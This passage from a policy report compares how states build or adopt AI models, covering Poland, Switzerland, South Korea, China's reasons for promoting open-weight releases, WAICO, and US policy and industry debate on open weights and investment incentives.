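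The chatbot disappointed as many raters as it pleased, so it is not yet a success. But people who rate a chatbot may be unusually annoyed or pleased, and nobody has published ratings for a closed model doing the same job. The results also don't support a claim made before the launch by Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, which praised models like PLLuM for letting governments be sovereign "without compromising on performance or user experience".

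The model may be only part of the problem. The team's main difficulty was finding good data, because official instructions were sometimes outdated and almost never in a consistent format, and a stronger model would not have fixed that. The team therefore limited the assistant to material that the digital ministry controls, which leaves out much of what a citizen might ask about. PLLuM also created difficulties, since it is much smaller than general-purpose models and the team had to change the usual ways of writing prompts.

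The ministry has commissioned 11 more PLLuM models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. TechSociety's *PLLuM* dates them to 21 May 2026. In the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, a project partner says they can draft more than 20 types of official document and come with descriptions of their data sources. These are the developers' claims, and Poland has not provided results from offices to support them, although it has done so for the app.

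### Training from scratch in Switzerland and South Korea

Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights and paying for every stage. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Switzerland's model, Apertus, this way and released it in September 2025. They trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The consortium also published its data and code, as Mozilla notes, so a Swiss agency could check what Apertus was trained on, which it could not do with Qwen or DeepSeek.

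The consortium trained Apertus on an existing public research supercomputer, so the project is a poor guide to what a state without such a machine would pay. The release showed that public institutions can train and document a model of this size. The reported test scores do not measure whether Swiss ministries get useful work out of Apertus.

South Korea has spent far more and made teams compete to build its national model. The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two remained.

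*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total government budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the ministry rented computing power equal to about 3,000 H100 chips for three of the teams. It also spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news and broadcasts. For the third round, officials valued the six-month loan of chips at about 120 billion won, or roughly $90 million (Ahn, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

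The teams have to publish what they build, although accounts of this duty differ. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that the ministry, when it chose the five teams, said they had themselves proposed generous open-source terms allowing other companies commercial use. Kan and colleagues say the contest requires teams to publish all technical components. All four teams still competing in July 2026 released their latest models.

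The ministry also had to decide what "from scratch" means in the contest. In January 2026 it disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known AI developers, for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen with the weights already trained. Encoders are separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) quotes the vice minister as saying that a team may start from an open model's design but must "completely reset the weights" and train them again on its own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues add that the ministry settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

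Singapore built its national model on Qwen in the same months that South Korea disqualified a team for using a small part of Qwen. Singapore wanted a model that worked well in its region's languages, and building on a foreign model is a sensible shortcut to that. South Korea wanted proof that its own companies could build a complete model without a foreign base.

The ministry's next decision, to eliminate Motif in August 2026, is harder to defend. Motif was a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had joined as a replacement team. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. (Raschka's figures use a different scale.) According to Kan and colleagues, Motif's model was the best open model from outside China at the time.

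Motif came first on the benchmarks but could still finish last overall because of how the scores were weighted and how close they were. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. By the ministry's figures, the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert review and 5 on user testing. Motif came last on both expert review and user testing, so it gained at most 4 points over any rival on benchmarks and could lose as many as 7.4 on the other two combined.

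Kan and colleagues object that the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact" and that users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies. The ministry answered that Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable. It is fair for a state to pay for usability if it wants its agencies to use the result, but the test would have been more convincing if users had not known the companies' names. Motif formally objected to the outcome.

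By then the target was in doubt. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported on 11 October that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now aims to bring the models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. The ministry plans to pick the two winners in February 2027. In March it will start a separate programme for frontier models with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the original budget.

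Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both can survive, because companies and public institutions would probably choose the stronger model once there is one. Bae answers that much of industry needs models chosen for cost, speed, security and specialisation rather than size. He has a point about routine work, such as summarising letters, but the contest's winners will also have to compete with free Chinese and American models that do such work well. Korean ministries so far only plan to use the winners' models.

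### What each route cost and what it gave

| Case | Public money | Evidence of use | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, adopting DeepSeek | No total known | Installations; few repeat orders | Running the model and keeping the data |
| Singapore, adapting Qwen | S$70 million, shared with MERaLiON | A test ranking and a developer contest | The same, plus choice of base and regional data |
| Poland, adapting Llama and Mistral models | About €8 million by early 2025 plans | 600,000 uses in two months, mixed ratings | The same, plus language and official style |
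| Switzerland, training Apertus | Not separable from the existing supercomputer | Test scores | Full control of data, code and weights |
| South Korea, training several models | About $350 million, then $3.5 billion | Test scores and user trials | Domestic weights and the skill to train more |

Adopting a model gives a state most of the practical control it needs day to day. A district like Longgang can keep its data on its own network and continue using R1 whatever DeepSeek does next. Adapting a model also improves its performance in languages or types of document that the original developer neglected. The state still depends on other developers for new base models, but Singapore's moves from Llama and Gemma to Qwen suggest that a competent team can switch when a better one appears.

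Training a model from scratch removes that wait and lets a state choose the training data. A single attempt can be surprisingly cheap. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing for its model, experiments included, which is less than twice what Poland first budgeted for developing PLLuM and introducing it in its offices. Keeping up with the leading models is more expensive. South Korea set its target in June 2025, and within sixteen months it was planning to spend ten times as much on a second programme because those models had improved. A state that only wants a model to answer questions about birth certificates has little reason to keep up, and Poland's experience suggests it would do better to spend the money on organising its own documents.

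## Why does China encourage its companies to release weights?

The Chinese government encourages open release because it eases a shortage of compute, gives Chinese chipmakers models to work with, brings AI into industry faster and may spread Chinese standards abroad. The companies, for their part, want to become known, win over foreign customers who distrust them, and sell cloud and API services. Government and companies have mostly wanted the same thing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but they may not be following a single plan.

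### What the state gains

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Chinese companies also invest much less. Bloomberg estimated that China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at $98 billion.

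American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese labs cannot catch up just by spending more. When one lab publishes a base model, others can build on it instead of training their own. For example, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen to imitate its own R1 model, and claims that the result outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. Developers elsewhere also adapt and test the published models on their own machines. But labs still need enough chips to train the base models in the first place.

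*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian research institute Takshashila, rejects the theory that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. It argues that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity for running models, and that Alibaba, which has the most, also publishes the most. Luong notes that data centres in three regions with subsidised electricity were only 20% to 30% busy. A chip shortage could still explain why companies release the largest models, because an idle server in Gansu may not be suited to running a model the size of Kimi K3.

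Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips, because moving a program from CUDA to another company's chips takes extra work. Huawei can download an open-weight model, find the calculations that run slowly on its chips and improve the software for them, whereas with a closed model it would need the developer's help. Liang says Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage. He also says that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that Chinese factories still cannot make enough of them, and better software will not solve that.

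The government wants industry to use AI soon, partly to raise productivity while growth slows and the population ages. A manufacturer can download an open-weight model without negotiating a contract and, according to Luong, adapt it in days instead of months. Free models also suit a market where customers are reluctant to pay for software. Running the models still costs money, but several provinces have offered to cover some of it by giving cloud companies discounts of up to half on their electricity.

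The last benefit is influence over technical standards. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries using China's open models will "naturally accept" the standards and governance norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". A country that builds its services on Chinese models would adopt their data formats, tools and tests, and might then support those in international standards bodies.

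Zhang is describing something hoped for more than something that has already happened. Semafor reports that Chinese companies have shaped international standards before, including United Nations standards on facial recognition. Beijing also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. But they gained this influence by taking part in the drafting, and giving away models doesn't replace that. Singapore has already switched its national model from American base models to a Chinese one, and it could switch again.

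### The two loops

Luong argues that these benefits reinforce one another through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, Chinese labs publish models, developers around the world adopt and modify them, and the labs build on the results to make better models, which attract more developers. In the physical loop, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use AI and collect camera and machine data that can't be gathered from the internet. They use this data to improve their models, which can then do harder jobs and produce more data.

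Small models connect the two loops. A factory that wants to spot faulty parts can take a small open-weight model from the digital loop, fine-tune it on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest chips, with no need for a frontier model. Nvidia researchers cited by Luong estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to use than frontier models. She concludes that American export controls, which mainly restrict the chips needed for frontier training, do little to slow the physical loop.

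There is good evidence that Chinese companies build on each other's models. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a model for describing videos, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model. It is less clear that this work improves the original model. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said in August 2025 that publishing weights doesn't help his company improve its base model, though it can help it find customers. If he is right, the digital loop works mainly by spreading methods and saving other labs the cost of training, and much less by returning improvements to the lab that published the model.

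The evidence for the physical loop is weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. She does not tie the savings to an open-weight model or show that the factory's data improved a model used anywhere else. When a factory runs the model itself, the developer gets that data only if the factory agrees to share it.

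Beijing is trying to encourage companies to share data. It set up a National Data Administration in 2023 and lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts. But Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". Luong's physical loop is therefore best read as a forecast. It is plausible in a country with so many factories, but depends on companies sharing data they have good reasons to guard.

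### What the companies gain

A little-known company can become famous by publishing a good model. Zhipu (also Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said the company had realised it could become "really famous" by releasing its model and still earn money from its API and other partnerships. A reputation also helps a company hire researchers and raise money. The start-up MiniMax published popular models before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their price doubled on the first day of trading.

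Releasing weights can also help Chinese companies overcome distrust abroad. Li said that American customers "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company. They may still use the model if they can run it themselves or rent it from an American host. Zhipu earns no API fee from these customers, but it gains users it would not otherwise have had, and some may later pay for other services.

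Some founders give less commercial reasons. Liang said in a 2024 interview that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. By contrast, Yang said in March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, that releasing a leading model would very likely be irrational and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do it. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, he described the decision as a mix of belief and market strategy. He gave the example of a start-up that could train a legal assistant on top of K2 with its own tools.

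A company that gives away its weights has to earn money from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when developers run free Qwen models on its servers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI and so for the computing needed to run it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that to developers who build on Qwen. Customers were also renting more computing for other kinds of AI, so the revenue figure alone can't confirm their explanation.

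DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have no large cloud business, so they depend more on their APIs and on installing models for customers. Other companies can host the same models and charge less. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Alex He writes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is not very worried by this. Liang thinks that running a very large model cheaply is difficult even with the weights, so DeepSeek can still compete on cost and engineering.

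Moonshot has instead begun to charge more. In January 2026 its Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $4.81. Kimi K3 costs $6 on the same basis, five times as much as K2.5. K3's weights are still free to download, but its licence requires large hosts to sign separate agreements with Moonshot, which could give the company another source of income.

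Competition also pushes companies to release weights. Developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026, and a company that charges for a model has to persuade customers not to use a free one. Baidu's chief executive was among the strongest defenders of closed models in China, yet in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Stanford HAI calls this a U-turn and says the success of freely licensed models had pressured other developers to follow.

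### What Beijing has put in writing

China supported open technology long before DeepSeek. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows. The government's 2017 plan for AI encouraged open-source platforms to combine the work of companies, universities and the state. These policies were meant to reduce China's dependence on foreign software, and exporting models became a major aim only later.

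The foreign-policy side became more prominent in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang said there that China "actively promotes open source development" and was willing to work on it with other countries, China Daily reported. The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text published by Xinhua, describes AI as an "international public good". The plan supports open-source AI and cross-border co-operation, which Stanford HAI reads as an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models.

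The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in August with its "AI+" plan, which is mainly about using AI throughout the Chinese economy. It sets targets for science, industry, public services and government, and supports open-source communities. It encourages universities to count open-source contributions alongside publications when evaluating researchers, which gives academics a reason to publish code and models. The plan also promises to help countries in the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities. In September, however, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a framework for AI standards that emphasised the risks of open-source models.

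President Xi Jinping personally backed the policy on 17 July 2026, in his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the speech. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and criticised countries that apply the idea of national security too broadly.

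Xi mentioned open source once in the speech and promised nothing about model weights. Alex He notes that neither the speech nor the conference's other main statements explicitly committed China to open-source models. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, therefore overstates the case when it says that the speech made China's lead in open models "explicit state policy". Another official at the conference went further than Xi and said that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

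On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments published an action plan for international co-operation on AI. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which include sharing open-source ecosystems, widening access to computing power and developing standards jointly. Like the earlier texts, the plan encourages openness in general and lets each company decide which models to publish.

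### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an international body to promote its approach. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The founders included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no Western country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

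A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. WAICO is meant to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The matching work includes encouraging members to build open-source ecosystems together.

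Alongside the launch, Xi promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system. He did not limit these commitments to WAICO's members. The training offer is modest. Even if only members received the places, each country apart from China would get an average of fewer than 30 a year.

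WAICO has done little so far beyond establishing itself. Eight more countries had joined by early August, but it had not yet settled its leadership. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that WAICO had 38 members and that China had just become the first to ratify the agreement. China was still preparing the organisation for full operation. WAICO is only four months old, so it is too early to expect it to have trained many people or to credit it with spreading AI.

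Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another international institution that Beijing created, and write that WAICO's main offer is access to models instead of loans. The comparison overlooks that anyone can download Qwen without joining WAICO, while a country has to deal with a development bank to get a loan. Membership can therefore add only what a download lacks, such as training, computing power and a say in standards, and China has so far promised these on a small scale.

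Membership is also a weak sign of whose technology a country uses. Cameroon was a founding member, but the head of its IT agency told Semafor in July that the country was testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore built its national model on Qwen but was not on SESEC's August list of members. India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were not on it either. In *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to steer the Global South towards Chinese technology. She calls the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is working.

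### Kimi K3 and the question of a single plan

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day countries signed the WAICO agreement. The model ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Moonshot promised to publish its weights by the end of the month and did so on 27 July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction without models as good as this. The timing was especially useful because Washington had restored foreigners' access to Fable 5 only about two weeks earlier. China could offer visiting ministers a model that was nearly as strong and that no government could switch off once its weights were published.

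DigiChina describes the release of K3 as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. Coordination is possible, but the public evidence for it is weak. The dates are suggestive, but a company that wants publicity also has good reason to launch a model during a large AI conference in its own country. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, found Moonshot's stand rather bare, with staff offering visitors a chance to win free tokens if they followed the company on social media. Moonshot's licence for K3 was also stricter than the one for K2, which is odd if the model was meant to help developing countries.

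Alibaba's behaviour that week is just as hard to interpret. It had kept its top Max models closed since late 2025, while publishing smaller ones. On 19 July it previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said that it would release the weights. Ferrari connects this to Xi's speech two days earlier. But Moonshot had announced K3 only three days before, and Alibaba may simply not have wanted a rival to have the best open-weight model in China. Alibaba's engineers and managers had also disagreed in January, when the engineers wanted to publish everything and the managers cared more about income from the API. That dispute suggests that the company was not following a state plan.

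ByteDance is a clearer counterexample. It publishes some smaller models but keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Beijing has not made it release them. DeepSeek doesn't fit the idea of a central plan either. A hedge fund financed it, and Stanford HAI finds that it succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang, to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. The state seems to have built a policy around DeepSeek's success after noticing it, although it had been praising open source for years.

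The number of models released doesn't settle the matter either. Luong links state support to the growth in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. Over the same period the American total rose from 213 to 622, so the United States added about 100 more open models than China without a comparable state campaign. China's total grew much faster in percentage terms, but from a very low base.

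The state still mattered. Stanford HAI finds that it helped mostly indirectly, by educating engineers, funding research and supporting the construction of computing centres, and that some local governments now fund open-source projects specifically. Beijing also chose not to stop companies from publishing their best models. The evidence fits a government that made open release easier and later promoted it abroad, while each company decided for itself whether to release its weights.

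Either the Chinese government or the companies could end the supply of open models, which matters for any country that relies on them. Schaefer says that rising training costs make closed models more tempting for companies, and that stronger models are riskier to release. Alex He expects China to become more protective if its companies catch up with or overtake American ones, which is consistent with Yang's 2024 comments about leaders and laggards. Kotasthane and colleagues predict that Beijing will begin to restrict releases around late 2028, perhaps by delaying them abroad or limiting access to the most capable models. Restrictions may come sooner, since officials were already discussing limits with leading developers by July 2026, and Beijing has since drafted export controls on AI technology.

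## Why does the United States support open-weight models, and who objects?

The US government supports American open-weight models because it wants businesses, researchers and governments around the world to build on them instead of on Chinese ones. It has supported them mostly by leaving developers alone. Its main export programme sells a complete American AI stack, but many governments that want control of their AI are not looking for one. The main economic objection comes from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argues that if anyone can download a model almost as good as the best, companies will invest less in training better ones. Open-weight models do put downward pressure on prices, but there is little sign so far that they have stopped that investment.

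### The Action Plan of July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration said that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value" (archived text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Zhang Huibin makes a similar argument for China, that countries which adopt a model also adopt the standards that come with it. The administration wanted the leading open models to be "founded on American values". Its more ordinary reasons included privacy and independence from a single supplier.

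The plan gave agencies modest instructions. It left the decision to publish weights with developers and promised them a "supportive environment". Several agencies were to help create a market where start-ups and academics could buy computing power without long contracts. They were also to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to companies' computing, models and data. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to write a new plan for federal AI research, and a Commerce Department agency was to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

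None of these measures funds the training of a leading open-weight model. Lambert welcomed the plan in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, but pointed out that the research scheme gives small amounts of computing to many groups. Spreading the government's chips across all of academia would leave no single institution with enough to train a large model. He also thought American companies published few open models mainly because doing so had little business value, which the plan did not change.

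The clearest support since then has been an exemption from the voluntary testing framework of August 2026. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open models from American companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported an exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. These accounts are hard to check because the framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in October.

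If the exemption works as described, a company that publishes its weights can release a model immediately, while a closed rival may have to wait up to 30 days. This concession was small in August, when no American open-weight model was close to the frontier. It would be much larger if an American company published the weights of a frontier model, because nobody could recall them if later tests found a problem.

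Open models hardly feature in the administration's wider technology policy. In August the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that names 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages, although they list 12 branches of AI. The omission may not mean much, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and OSTP still had to produce a separate AI plan.

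Officials were also divided about Chinese open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in July that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, publicly championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and some threatened sanctions.

### A full stack for buyers who want control

The American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program, carries out an executive order to promote American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

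Companies apply to the programme in groups. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration requires each group to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications. An American company has to lead the group, and American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. US officials then offer foreign buyers a menu of approved packages. Approved groups can also get referrals to federal lenders and faster export licence reviews, but the government does not promise them a loan or a licence.

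The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the department named the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

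Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind a model in a package, but an open-weight model can come from a foreign developer if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A package could therefore include Switzerland's Apertus or a model from France's Mistral, but not Qwen or Kimi, because the department excludes open-weight models developed by companies from China and other "countries of concern". The rule does not mention derivatives, so it is unclear whether a package could include SEA-LION, which AI Singapore builds on Qwen.

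A ministry that runs its own open-weight model is trying to reduce the number of foreign companies that can interrupt its work, but a full-stack package puts American suppliers in every layer. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2026 that many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves. According to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), they advise offering these countries carefully evaluated open-weight models, better protection for sensitive data and work for local partners.

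The programme already makes some concessions of this kind. A foreign company can supply the hardware or the model in a package for its home country if the Commerce Department decides this serves American interests. A buyer can also take only part of a package. From 30 November, companies could apply for help with a single foreign deal without offering a full stack (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

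Even with these concessions, buyers of American hardware remain exposed to US export policy. The Commerce Department issued new limits on chip exports on the same day it named the 33 groups. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires licences for five more countries and restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo. A government keeps a model it has downloaded regardless of US policy, but it may need US permission to buy more chips to run it.

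The programme may also add little to what companies would sell anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could become a way of approving deals the industry was already pursuing. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The first approvals came less than a month ago, so there are no sales yet to judge the programme by.

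### The industry letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July 2026. Four days earlier, news had come out that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort behind the letter, which had 235 signatories by 2 August.

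The expanded version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that American leadership depends on how widely AI spreads through the economy, not on having the best model. Most tasks do not need a frontier model, so a business can use a cheap open one for routine work and pay for a stronger one when it has to. Many companies can adapt and host the same open model, which makes them compete on price. Customers also keep control of their data and whatever they build.

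The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release, but argue that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed suppliers is also dangerous. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

They also defend distillation (training on another model's outputs) as a normal technique, but accept that some uses are unlawful. Two days before the letter, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Lambert had already argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation could explain only a small part of the model's quality.

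Most signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers that run them. Hosts such as Together AI can sell access to models that somebody else paid to train. Uber and Spotify, which also signed, buy AI and would benefit from lower prices. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

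Google and OpenAI sell closed models, but they signed the letter over the following weekend. They gave up little by signing, since the letter does not ask any company to publish its weights. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because open models compete with the closed ones it sells.

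The letter's claim about competition is well supported. Kimi K2.5 was far cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 came out. But because these models are Chinese, the evidence shows that open weights benefit customers, not that they strengthen American leadership.

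Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments and universities can neither train a frontier model nor afford to rely entirely on closed ones, so they will build on open models whatever Washington does. If Washington restricted American releases, they would use Chinese models. This is a good argument against restrictions, but it does not explain who will pay for American models that are good enough to compete.

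### Do free models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had questioned this a week before the letter. In a 17 July post, which onusoz (2026) copied in full, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. He did not want a ban, and OpenAI later signed the letter.

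Ball had explained in June, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), that a laboratory has only a few months after release to recover the cost of a model before rivals catch up and its profit margins shrink. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on training a model. After running costs, it earns $500 million a month while the model is clearly ahead and $100 million a month once a comparable open-weight model appears. If its lead lasts six months, it earns $3 billion in that time, for a profit of $1 billion. If the lead lasts three months, it earns $1.8 billion over the same six months and loses $200 million. Investors who expect the second result will not pay for the training.

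Lambert, who supports open models, agrees with Ball that lower margins leave the laboratories with less to reinvest, and that investors will value them less and give them less money. But he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

The most direct reply to Ball is *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Stout argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers switch, the better model was not worth its price, which is ordinary competition. He adds that Ball cannot claim both that a lead is valuable and that open models remove the incentive to gain one. But the example above shows that both claims can be true. The lead is worth $500 million a month in both cases, though in the second it ends too soon to pay for the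 training.

There are better reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Closed rivals also end a laboratory's lead. If OpenAI can match an Anthropic model within four months, an open-weight model that arrives in the fifth month takes away much less than the example suggests. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that open-weight models also cost money to run, so they limit how much a closed developer can charge above its running costs but do not push the price to zero.

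The big American companies also kept investing heavily in 2025, after DeepSeek published R1. They might have invested more without competition from open models, so this does not disprove Ball's argument, but it is evidence against any claim that one strong open model is enough to stop investment.

Slower investment might not be bad either, and "decelerationist" is a criticism only to people who want the frontier to move as fast as possible. Lambert considers slower investment a net benefit, because society would have more time to deal with new capabilities while cheaper models spread AI through the economy. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately pace the development of automated AI research. Falling profits would be a crude way to pace it, since they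 could also reduce spending on safety.

### Would the state have to pay?

Ball also claims that if companies cannot profit from training models, governments will end up providing them as a kind of "digital public infrastructure". He called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape", a phrase that Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also reported. He wrote that when he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models cheaply and then give them away. He added that every supporter of open weights he had met eventually conceded that governments would end up providing the models.

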